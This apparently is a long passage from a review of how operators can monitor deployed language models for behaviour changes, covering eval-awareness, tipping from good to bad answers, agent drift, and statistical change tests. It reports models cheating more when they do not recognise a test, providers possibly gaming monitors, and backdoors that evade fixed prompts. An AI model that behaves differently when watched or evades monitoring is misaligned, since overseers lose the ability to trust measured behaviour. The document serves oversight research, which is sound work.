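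Other researchers have tried to measure the effect and got conflicting results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

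*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) studied how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the success rate in opposite directions. What a prompt appears to be testing may therefore matter more than whether it looks like a test. The line that peralice added also described what the benchmark measured, which might explain part of the disagreement.

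A monitor can still work when the model recognises its tests, because it compares test answers with earlier test answers. It can mislead when an update changes how often the model recognises them. If an update raised Fable 5.2's recognition of the cheating task from never to always, with the same effect as peralice's extra line, measured cheating would fall by 27 percentage points even if the model cheated just as often in real use. The monitor could also miss a real change, if behaviour got worse in real use while the answers to recognised tests stayed the same.

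*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument" and measures it without claiming to remove it. An operator could at least check how easily models can tell the monitor's prompts from real use, using the software provided by *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026).

Providers can react to monitoring too. Chauvin and colleagues point out that a provider could identify a monitor's prompts and give consistent answers only to those. They consider this risky for the provider, since inconsistencies elsewhere could expose it.

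### How a response might tip from good to bad

An AI system might also build up to a break without an update, much as some price jumps follow a rise in volatility rather than news. The most detailed proposal is *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2025). The two physicists argue that a response can start well and then suddenly turn wrong or dangerous because the model's attention is spread over more and more words.

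A language model represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers. An attention head, one of the model's components, compares the latest token with those before it and takes a weighted average of all their vectors. The weights always add up to 1, so each new token leaves less weight for the others. In Johnson and Huo's simplified head, the next token is the one whose vector has the largest dot product with this average. The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when both are long and point in similar directions.

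Let P stand for the prompt, G for good output and B for bad output. A response tips after a good start if

P·G > P·B and G·B > G·G.

A response tips from good to bad when the prompt favours good output but each good word makes bad output more attractive than another good word, meaning G·B is greater than G·G. If the prompt favours bad output, the response is bad from the beginning. If the prompt favours good output and G·B is less than G·G, the response stays good. G·B can exceed G·G only if B is a longer vector than G, so tipping depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions.

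For a prompt with no good words in it, the number of good words before the tip is

*n*\* = *e*^(P·G − G·G) × (P·G − P·B) / (G·B − G·G),

rounded up. Suppose that P·G and G·G are both 1, P·B is 0.55 and G·B is 1.1. The exponential is then 1, so every token gets the same weight, and *n*\* is 0.45/0.1 = 4.5, or five words.

| Good words so far | Weight on the prompt | Lead of good over bad |
|---|---|---|
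| 0 | 1.00 | 0.450 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.175 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.038 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.17 | −0.008 |

The good word's lead over the bad one shrinks at every step, but at temperature 0 the text contains five good words and then a bad one, so someone reading only the text would have no warning. At a temperature of 0.1, with only these two options, the probability of a bad word would rise from 1 per cent at the first word to 15 per cent at the second and 48 per cent at the fifth. An operator could see this rise in the log probabilities, or by running the same prompt many times and counting how often a bad word appeared before the sixth word.

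In this simplified head, the prompt and the model's training determine the tipping point before the response begins. Johnson and Huo conclude that saying "please" hardly matters, because polite words have little to do with good or bad answers. Their only test in 2025 simulated the same head the formula describes, so it confirmed the algebra but provided no evidence about real models.

### Tests on real models

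*Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) provided the evidence from real models. Johnson and Huo first used GPT-2, an old OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, at a low temperature. Some answers were bad from the start, and others turned bad after a run of good output. The model's answers about vaccines, self-harm or hurting people could also switch between good and bad depending on earlier questions about the shape of the Earth.

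Johnson and Huo then tested the formula on six models with 124 million to 410 million parameters. Each model answered three loaded questions, such as "Is the Earth flat?", and a harmless control question. They located good and bad output in each model's internal space by averaging its internal vectors over six example phrases of each kind. In 15 of 16 cases, the formula correctly predicted whether tipping would be immediate or delayed, after they excluded two cases that were too close to call.

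The formula got 16 of the 18 cases right, only three more than a rule that always predicted immediate tipping. Even if the two disagreed in just three cases and the formula was right each time, that would happen by luck one time in eight. The 18 cases are also not independent, because they use the same three questions and similar models. Most of them involve responses that were bad from the start, so they provide little evidence about the more worrying case of a good response that later turns bad.

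The "observed" tipping points in this test also came from the models' internal vectors, not from the text. As a separate check, Johnson and Huo had the AI model Claude classify 704 generated sentences as good or bad, and manual labels agreed with it. The classifications matched the internal measure in 16 of the 18 cases. Both mismatches involved negation, as in "The Earth is not flat", which the internal measure treated as bad. But "bad" included off-topic and garbled sentences, which very small models often produce, as well as harmful ones.

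*Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, May 2026) added Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model, and reported 19 correct predictions out of 21. The difference between the good and bad scores was tiny in Pythia's early layers and 405 times larger in its last layer. A monitor would therefore need access to the late layers, which the provider has but an ordinary endpoint user does not.

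The July extension, *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, 2026), replaces the single head with a stack of layers. The response now tips when the prompt's share of the final mixture falls below

(G·B − G·G) / [(P·G − P·B) + (G·B − G·G)].

In the numerical example this is 0.1/0.55, or 18 per cent, and the prompt's weight passes it between the fourth and fifth words. Each extra layer adds some of the prompt back into the mixture, so the response tips later, although the delay levels off in the version Huo and Johnson simulated. To get this result, they leave out word order, use one attention head per layer and replace the matrices that a model learns in training with ones that change nothing. Their test on the same seven real models again gives 19 out of 21, so it adds little new evidence that the formula predicts when a response will tip.

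None of the seven models is a modern chatbot with safety training. Johnson and Huo acknowledge that such training could separate good and bad output enough that the tipping condition never holds for a given topic, though they expect that other topics or hostile prompts could still meet it. For larger models, they cite the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that found harmful content in 53 per cent of 1,200 ChatGPT responses to risky prompts. This shows that a large model can give harmful answers, but not that shifting attention caused them. In the journal version, *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts* (Johnson and Huo, 2026), they call their picture "extremely simplified" and compare it to a paper plane.

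An independent test partly supports the underlying spin-bath picture of attention. Bhattacharjee and Lee (2025), in *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention*, examined all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 on 20 factual questions. For the best head, the correlation between the theory's score and the model's actual preference was about −0.70, so the head tended to push against the answer the model preferred. But even if no head were related to the answers, the best of 144 independent heads would reach a correlation this strong about one time in ten.

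Bhattacharjee and Lee also switched off individual heads on one prompt. Removing the best head hardly changed the result, while removing one with a low correlation changed it considerably. They conclude that many heads interact to produce an answer, which makes a formula based on one effective head less plausible. When they raised the temperature, GPT-2's output became more random without a sharp transition. They did not test whether the formula predicts when a response tips.

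### Warning signs in text alone

No study discussed here has measured a precursor of a model's first bad turn from its outputs alone. Johnson and Huo came closest in their May paper, which used chat logs that Stanford researchers had collected from 19 people who reported psychological harm. The logs contained 207,443 chatbot turns that had earlier conversation to learn from. The share of earlier turns with bad content best predicted whether the next one would be bad, with an odds ratio of 4.7, where 1 means no association. A bad user message immediately before the turn had an odds ratio of 2.7. Conversation length made no significant difference.

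Johnson and Huo published their theory 11 months before the logs appeared and regard the result as a successful prediction. But a simpler explanation is that some conversations are about delusions throughout, so one that already contains many bad turns is likely to contain more. The sample also included only people who had reported harm, which raises the same problem as studying only crashes.

More importantly, the best predictor, the share of bad turns, gives no early warning before the first bad turn by the user or the chatbot, because until then it is zero. Johnson and Huo also found that the chatbot's bad turns clustered together, with an autocorrelation of 0.09 compared with −0.07 when they shuffled the turns within each conversation, which shows that bad behaviour persists once it has started. A bad message from the user could come before the chatbot's first bad turn, but it is a sign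 in the input rather than in the chatbot's behaviour, and the analysis did not test first turns separately.

There is some evidence of critical slowing down in text, but it comes from conversations between people. *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (Litchiowong, 2026) studied 652 discussions between Wikipedia editors, some of which turned hostile. Before the hostility, several measures became more variable, including how differently the two people used words and how differently they seemed to feel about the same word. The effects were small. The largest was 0.36 standard deviations, or an AUC of about 0.60 if the scores are normally distributed. The measure of feeling also used messages from later in the same conversation, so it could not have given a live warning. Results from a second set of 1,169 discussions were mixed.

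Larger language models can shift abruptly too, but the evidence again comes from their internal states. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tracked those states in Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B after giving the models misinformation. Sometimes a model's stance held at first and then changed suddenly. An equation that switches between several regimes predicted these shifts better than one with a single regime.

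### Feedback in conversations and long-running agents

An AI agent working through a long, multi-step task can feed its own outputs back into its later inputs. *Agent Drift* (2026) suggests that one needlessly long answer can set a precedent for more. In the equation *x*ₜ₊₁ = *a x*ₜ + noise, *a* would be the share of a habit that carries over to the next step. If a growing memory slowly pushed *a* towards 1, the agent would show critical slowing down.

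Evidence so far from multi-turn conversations suggests the opposite. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured how far the token probabilities of three open models moved away from those of GPT-4.1, their reference model. In conversations of up to about ten turns, the distance levelled off instead of growing without limit. Reminding the models of their goal generally reduced it.

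Dongre and colleagues regressed each turn's change in distance on the current distance, much as Han and colleagues did for investor sentiment. The slope was negative, which they interpret as a force pulling the model back. But random noise around a constant level would also give a negative slope, because an unusually high value tends to precede a lower one. Averages could also hide a few conversations that change suddenly, and ten turns is very short compared with an agent task that lasts days.

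*Human Values Matter* (2026) compares the autocorrelation of population size across simulated communities of AI agents. It was 0.985 in the standard version and between 0.958 and 0.993 when the researchers removed one of the agents' values. At 0.993, a disturbance takes about 99 steps to fade by half, compared with 46 in the standard version. This suggests that some communities recover more slowly than others, but it does not show autocorrelation rising in one community before it collapses.

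Memory can also distort an agent's behaviour. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent loses details when it repeatedly summarises its notes, and how accumulated errors can move it away from its instructions. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of a user's preferences, such as impatience or a wish to save money. The models applied these preferences to tasks where they did not belong, and chose worse settings for their software tools. This happened in 38 to 83 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 12 per cent for neutral memories. A monitor that opens a new account for every test would miss this problem, because a new account has no memories.

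Some breaks inside an agent are sudden. When a conversation approaches its length limit, the surrounding software may replace the older part with a summary, and *Governance Decay* (2026) found that the summary can leave out the operator's rules. The agent's earlier behaviour would give no warning of this, but the length of the conversation would.

Unlike an investor, an operator who suspects a gradual build-up can copy an agent at several points in a long task, give each copy the same small disturbance, such as one very long answer, and count the steps until its behaviour returns to normal. If later copies take longer, the agent is recovering more slowly, and the operator doesn't have to infer this from autocorrelation in a single history. Dongre and colleagues ran a limited version of this experiment using reminders. After a reminder, the distance from the reference dropped immediately for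 most models and in some cases rose again in later turns.

### Feedback through retraining

Training also creates a slower kind of feedback, because users' conversations and AI-written web pages can become training data for the next model. *Here’s why turning to AI to train future AIs*, by Science News, reports that models trained only on their own responses may become more biased or start producing nonsense, a problem researchers call model collapse.

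*Entropy Collapse* (2025) argues that this kind of collapse gives no critical-slowing-down signal, because the system jumps to a less varied state before its recovery slows. It proves this only for a particular class of mathematical models. Some sudden jumps do give a warning. In the example from Guttal and colleagues, the system also drops suddenly to a much lower level, but its recovery slows first.

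Even if feedback through retraining did produce a warning, users would have trouble seeing it, because the effects of months of feedback arrive on the day the provider releases the new model. For example, if a new version came out every three months, monthly refusals might run 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 8, 8, 8. Refusals increase only from one version to the next, so nine months of monitoring gives only three points on the trend. The series is flat within each version, so a daily monitor would find two ordinary breaks and no sign of either beforehand.

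## How well do change tests on model outputs work?

Updates usually come without warning, so operators can at best expect to notice them soon afterwards. Researchers have built several tests to detect such changes. Most are two-sample tests, like the one Kukacka and Barunik ran on simulated share prices, but they compare a model's answers from two periods or two endpoints. The best are now cheap to run and very sensitive, but an alarm often reveals little about whether the change matters.

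### Comparing whole answers

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) examined whether companies that host Meta's Llama models serve the models Meta released. A host might, for example, save money by quantising a model, which means storing its weights less precisely. Anyone can download the original weights, so the researchers could run the original models and compare their answers with those from each host's endpoint.

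Their test sends about 25 prompts and collects an average of ten answers to each from both sources. It then lines up pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic is

average matches within the first set + average matches within the second set − 2 × average matches between the sets.

Suppose two answers from the original model match at 20 of 50 positions on average, and so do two answers from the endpoint, but an answer from the model matches an answer from the endpoint at only 17. The statistic is 20 + 20 − (2 × 17) = 6. If the two distributions were the same, it would be close to zero. To find out how large it could be by chance, the test repeats the calculation many times with both sets of answers drawn from the original model.

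In simulations, the test typically detected 77.4 per cent of quantised or watermarked versions. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as AI-generated.) Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints at nine companies in the summer of 2024, and 11 produced outputs that differed from those of Meta's weights. Each audit cost less than $1. On one set of prompts, the outputs of Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model were about as far from those of Meta's original as the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo were. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its endpoints passed. The paper discloses his connection to the company and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

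Others have had less success with the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that it detected quantised versions of smaller models less than 20 per cent of the time, and often no more than the 5 per cent expected from false alarms. The paper also found large distances between copies of the same model, even at a reputable host.

### Log-probability tracking

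If an update lowers a token's probability from 60 to 54 per cent, an operator who sees only the chosen tokens needs about 1,200 answers from before the update and as many from after it to have a good chance of noticing. Only a few are needed if the operator can also see the log probabilities.

Chauvin and colleagues built their method on this. It has four steps.

1. Send the letter "x" and request one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Do this ten times in each period.
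2. Calculate each token's average log probability in each period. Providers list only the top 5 to 20 tokens, so if a token is missing from a response, use the lowest value in that response, since the true value can't be higher.
3. For each token, take the absolute difference between its two averages. The test statistic *S* is the mean of these differences.
4. Pool all the responses, split them at random into two equal groups and recalculate *S*. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an *S* at least as large as the real one.

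Here is a small invented example with two tokens and three responses from each period.

| | Before | Average | After | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | −0.50, −0.51, −0.52 | −0.51 | −0.60, −0.61, −0.62 | −0.61 |
| "It" | −1.18, −1.19, −1.20 | −1.19 | −1.04, −1.05, −1.06 | −1.05 |

The differences are 0.10 and 0.14, so *S* is 0.12. There are 20 ways to split six responses into a first and a second group of three, and only the real split and the same split with the groups swapped give an *S* this large. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.1. With three responses on each side, it can't be lower, however large the change. With ten on each side, there are 184,756 possible splits, so the p-value can be much smaller.

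One letter is enough to detect an update that has nothing to do with the letter, because fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new examples) usually adjusts all the weights and so slightly changes the answer to almost any prompt. Gao and colleagues saw the same effect when they fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code and could soon detect the change in how it continued Wikipedia articles. Longer prompts helped Chauvin and colleagues very little, with an AUC only about one percentage point higher for a 33-token prompt than for "x".

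Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five open models. They fine-tuned some for 1 to 512 steps, deleted some of the weights in others, and added random noise to the rest. The table compares their method with Model Equality Testing and an exam of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, using AUC to measure how well each separates these altered models from unaltered ones.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost of hourly monitoring per year |
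|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Small exam | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

Log-probability tracking's overall lead over the exam is small, and the intervals overlap, but its advantage is clearer for small changes. To reach an AUC of 0.9, Model Equality Testing needed half the weights to be deleted, the exam needed one in 16, and log-probability tracking needed one in 1,024 or fewer. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which changes the model much less than ordinary fine-tuning. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a single ordinary step.

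The yearly costs cover one answer to each prompt every hour, so collecting the ten new answers for a full test takes ten hours. Running a full test every hour would cost about ten times as much, which is still only $1.40 a year for log-probability tracking.

The availability of log probabilities limits the method more than cost does. Chauvin and colleagues could reach 710 endpoints through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, but only 164 (23 per cent) returned log probabilities. Providers can also make the method more expensive. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own service.

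### How often do endpoints change?

Chauvin and colleagues collected over 1.7 million responses from 189 endpoints in their field study. They had no confirmed changes to set the alarm threshold with, so they chose a strict one. They calculated *S* for each pair of neighbouring 24-hour windows and reported a change only if *S* was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and above 1.0. An *S* of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7.

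They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven of the ten providers. The endpoints had a combined 42.8 years of monitoring, so the rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, or one about every 14 months. The rate varied widely between providers. Fireworks AI had 2.2 changes per endpoint per year. OpenAI had none in 6.9 endpoint-years, although the average rate would have produced about six.

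The true rate could be higher, because the threshold would miss tiny changes like those the method detected in the benchmark. It could also be lower, because no provider confirmed any of the 37, so nobody knows how many were real. Two were probably duplicates, because they appeared on both free and paid endpoints for the same model. In another case, the text of the tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text.

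Chauvin and colleagues point out that 34 of the 37 changes affected models with openly available weights, which users might expect to be more stable. But most of the endpoints they monitored served such models. A host can also still change its own copy of an open-weight model or the software that runs it.

### Border inputs

Most endpoints don't return log probabilities. For these, some of the same researchers developed another method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are tied or nearly tied as the most likely first token of the answer. Even a tiny update to the model can break the tie.

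The theory is about what happens as the temperature approaches zero. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, the first has probability *p*, and an update changes the gap between their scores by a small amount *δ*. The first token's probability then changes by about *δp*(1 − *p*)/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and the random noise in a single answer has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Squaring the change and dividing by the noise gives the sensitivity:

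*δ*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*T*².

If one token has the higher score, the model almost always picks it as the temperature *T* approaches zero, so *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks much faster than *T*² and the sensitivity falls to zero. If the scores are tied, *p* stays at one half at every temperature, so the sensitivity grows without limit. The paper proves that the same two outcomes occur for any number of tokens and for almost every small change to the weights.

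The table shows how many answers an operator would need before and after an update that raises the first token's score by 0.02.

| Temperature | Answers needed if the tokens were tied | Answers needed if the first token already led by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 157,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 9.6 million |
| 0.01 | 19 | more than anyone could collect |

When two tokens start out equally likely, the update raises the first token's probability from 50 to 88 per cent at a temperature of 0.01, but only to 50.5 per cent at a temperature of 1.

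Exact ties should almost never happen in theory, but they are easy to find in practice. The researchers attribute this to computers rounding the scores and to small variations between identical requests. The theorem is therefore more useful for choosing prompts than for describing what happens on a real server. The researchers also noticed that many endpoints don't behave as the theory predicts at a temperature of exactly zero.

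The method finds border inputs by sending many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those whose answers vary across the three tries. It then collects 50 reference answers to each of five border inputs. Whenever the operator wants to check for a change, it collects three new answers to each.

The simplest rule, raising an alarm whenever a token appears in one set of answers but not the other, would cause far too many false alarms with only three new answers. If two tokens are equally likely, all three answers will be the same a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore measured how far the token frequencies had moved and averaged this over the five prompts. In their field study, they also reported only changes that lasted at least four days.

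On altered versions of nine small open models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, the next-best method that uses only text, reached 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. Log-probability tracking was slightly more accurate and cost about the same per request, at $0.14 a year for one request an hour compared with $2.20 for 15.

The researchers looked for border inputs on 131 endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. They found at least one on 102 endpoints (78 per cent) and the full five on 91. They had left out expensive endpoints, so the result may not apply to the most capable models. Two endpoints couldn't be tested because they hid the model's reasoning, including the first token.

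In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, almost three times the rate in the earlier study. However, eight events are too few for a precise estimate, and the two studies used different endpoints and alarm rules. Together AI's public changelog confirms at least one of the eight changes. It shows that on January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for a model from Mistral to a different model with twice as many parameters.

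### From any change to a particular behaviour

An alarm from these methods shows that the output distribution has changed, but users may not notice any difference. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between pairs of endpoints with the difference in how well the two solved programming problems. Distance explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in that difference. Some pairs were far apart even though both failed nearly every problem, because one gave plausible but incorrect code and the other gave nonsense.

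*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test for changes in a behaviour the operator chooses, such as toxicity. A separate program scores each answer for that behaviour from 0 to 1, and the test compares the old and new models' scores on the same prompts. The test ignores differences smaller than a tolerance *ε*, which the operator sets.

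The test keeps a running total *W*, which starts at 1. A small neural network learns from earlier scores which values are more typical of the old model and gives each score a number *φ* between −½ and ½. After each prompt, the test multiplies *W* by

[1 + *φ*(old model's score) − *φ*(new model's score)] / *e*^*ε*.

If the models differ by no more than the tolerance, *W* does not tend to grow. The test raises an alarm when *W* reaches 20, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5 per cent, however often the operator checks. Statisticians call a total with this property an e-process.

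Suppose *φ* is always 0.1 for the old model's scores and −0.1 for the new model's. With no tolerance, *W* grows by 20 per cent per prompt and passes 20 after 17 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.1, it takes 37 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.2, *W* shrinks, so there is no alarm.

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training, saving ten versions of each during the process. With up to 2,000 prompts and no tolerance, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 almost 80 per cent of the time. When they compared each original model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5 per cent.

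In another test, Llama 3 became more toxic after fine-tuning on each of five groups of harmless tasks. The most toxic version was trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, and it was even more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. An operator who checked only the tasks in the training data would have missed the increase in toxicity.

Choosing the tolerance is the difficult part. In the strictest version of the toxicity test, Richter and colleagues set it to the difference that a change in Llama 3's sampling settings would cause. For translation, they used the difference between asking for a translation with and without examples. With that tolerance, the translation test detected a switch from Llama 3 to Aya, a multilingual model, in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts. This was an easy case because Aya's average score was much higher,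 at 0.297 compared with 0.168 for Llama 3. An alarm can therefore mean that the model has improved.

The method depends on a good scoring program. Researchers can measure toxicity fairly easily, but Richter and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a reliable way to score some important behaviours, such as deception, from prompts and answers alone.

### Word counts and sentiment

Simple features of the text can also reveal a change. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had five older OpenAI models write 110,000 fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. They measured features such as word count, vocabulary and sentiment, and used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare their distributions. This test resembles the Cramér–von Mises test but uses only the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.

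Dima and colleagues mixed texts from one model with texts from its successor and tested whether they could detect a small change in the proportions. Word count was one of the best features for this. With 11,000 texts in each sample, it detected a shift of 3 percentage points in 97 per cent of comparisons but never detected a shift of 2 points. With 22,000 texts, it detected a 2-point shift in 84 per cent of comparisons but never a 1-point shift.

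These results are suspiciously clear-cut. As in Kukacka and Barunik's unchanged markets, a rate of zero is lower than false alarms alone should produce. This suggests that the two samples shared most of their texts. An operator who collected new texts each time would get more noise and less predictable results near the threshold.

In another experiment, Dima and colleagues had Llama 3 write 3,000 book reviews, then added a line to the system prompt that called the model the "darkest and saddest LLM ever" but told it to ignore the description. Individual reviews still looked normal, but average sentiment, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.584 to 0.420, and the test easily detected the change. It also detected the effect of a similar line that called the model the brightest and happiest. That line lowered sentiment too, to 0.480, so the direction of the change did not show which line had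 been added.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

A dispute from 2023 shows how easily people can misread a real change. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. In the first version of the study, both models were tested on whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that accuracy fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent. The study seemed to confirm what many users already suspected, that the model was getting worse.

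But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tested the same models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In their view, neither could really do the task. Even when the March version listed the possible divisors, it usually didn't test them.

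A model's capabilities come mostly from its long initial training, but cheaper fine-tuning can change its behaviour at any time. The study showed that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but not that the model had lost a capability.

Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers in a revised version that October. The percentages of correct answers were as follows.

| | Primes | Composites | Overall |
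|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6 | 70.4 | 84.0 |
| June 2023 | 2.4 | 99.8 | 51.1 |

The March version still looks much better, and its 70.4 per cent on composites shows that it did not call everything prime. But the new composites were easier than those of Narayanan and Kapoor, who had left out any number with a factor below 30. The revised study drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67 per cent of those end in an even digit or a 5. Someone who called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84 per cent overall, the same as GPT-4 in March. The score is therefore weak evidence that the model could identify primes, though it may not have used this shortcut.

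The change in behaviour was still large. Chen and colleagues had told the model to think step by step, but the newer version mostly ignored the instruction, so the average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. A monitor that tracked only answer length would have detected this within a few answers and been less misleading than the accuracy score.

Whether such a change matters depends on the user. The June version was also more likely to add explanatory text around computer code, which reduced the share of its answers that a computer could run unedited from 52 to 10 per cent. A person can ignore the extra text, but a program that runs the answer would fail. The software developer Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had become worse, but suggested that OpenAI's lack of release notes might matter more.

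### What fixed prompts miss

The results of all these tests depend on which prompts are used. Gao and colleagues found that Fireworks AI's version of a small Llama 3.1 model passed the test when they asked it to continue Wikipedia articles, but failed it when they used programming problems and general questions. An operator who had used only the Wikipedia prompts would have concluded that the model matched Meta's original.

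Behaviour that appears only after rare inputs is much harder to detect. One example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers. Richter and colleagues say their test is not designed to find backdoors, because the toxicity scores would stay the same unless one of the prompts contained the phrase. Log-probability tracking might do better if someone installed the backdoor by fine-tuning, since that could also slightly change the answer to "x". The operator would then know that the model had changed but not that it had a backdoor. If the provider's software instead sent every request with the phrase to a different model, the answer to "x" would not change.

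Repeating the same prompts doesn't help a monitor find a change that affects very few requests. Suppose an update affects one request in 10,000. If a monitor uses 1,000 prompts chosen at random from ordinary traffic, there is about a 10 per cent chance that at least one is affected. That chance stays the same if the monitor sends those prompts every day, but rises to 95 per cent after a month if it sends 1,000 new ones each day. Even then, the monitor would have only a few strange answers among 30,000, and a test that compares whole distributions would almost certainly miss them. The operator would have to look for unusual individual answers instead, much as the turbulence index picks out unusual days.

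## How many false alarms and how much delay does continuous monitoring bring?

An operator who wants to notice the next model update has to keep testing for as long as the model is in use. Every test can raise a false alarm, and a stricter threshold makes false alarms rarer but real changes slower to detect. Chauvin and colleagues simply chose a very strict threshold for log-probability tracking, but statisticians can calculate how many false alarms and how much delay to expect from a given threshold.

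### Why repeating a 5 per cent test fails

Suppose an operator compares each day's answers with an accurate baseline and raises an alarm whenever the difference is significant at the 5 per cent level. If the model never changes, the first false alarm comes after 20 days on average. The chance of at least one false alarm is 79 per cent in a month and almost 100 per cent in a year.

Retesting all the answers collected so far after each new one still lets the chance of a false alarm grow, only more slowly. For normally distributed measurements, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19 per cent after 10 tests, 37 per cent after 100 and 53 per cent after 1,000. It keeps rising towards 100 per cent because each time the data double, half of them are new, and the average can stray again. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) calls this "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

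Simulations also show that checking an ordinary test repeatedly raises its false-alarm rate. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) ran 10,000 comparisons between identical groups, and the false-alarm rate of a repeated test climbed towards 100 per cent. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated a survey and checked the results after every ten respondents. Ordinary tests again raised far too many false alarms, while the rate for a method designed for repeated checks stayed below 5 per cent.

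Almost any permanent monitor will eventually raise a false alarm, so statisticians usually ask how long that takes. The average run length is the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. For the daily test, it is 20 days. A lower threshold shortens both the average run length and the detection delay. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the mean of a noisy series rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after observation 500. With a threshold of 2, the monitor raised the alarm 60 observations after the change. With a threshold of 1, it raised a false alarm at observation 112.

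A monitor can also have a long average run length and still be likely to raise a false alarm early. If a monitor tossed a coin at the start, raised an alarm at once on heads and otherwise waited for two million answers, its average run length would be about a million. Ramdas (2026), in *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models*, therefore also considers the stronger requirement that the chance of a false alarm within *n* observations be at most *n* divided by the target run length. With a target of a million, the chance of a false alarm in the first 10,000 answers could be at most 1 per cent.

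### The CUSUM method

The statistician E. S. Page introduced CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", in 1954. It needs two distributions, *f*₀ for observations before the change and *f*₁ for those after it. The monitor keeps a running total that starts at zero:

*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + ln[*f*₁(*x*ₙ)/*f*₀(*x*ₙ)]).

An observation raises the monitor's running total if it is more likely after the change than before, and lowers the total if it is less likely. The monitor sounds an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. The total can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't build up a deficit that would delay the next alarm.

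Suppose a model refuses 2 per cent of requests and the operator wants to detect a rise to 4 per cent. Each refusal adds ln(0.04/0.02), or 0.693, to a running total, and each non-refusal subtracts 0.0206. One refusal therefore cancels out about 34 non-refusals. At the old rate there are 49 non-refusals for every refusal, so the total keeps falling back to zero. At the new rate there are 24, so the total rises by an average of about 0.0079 per request.

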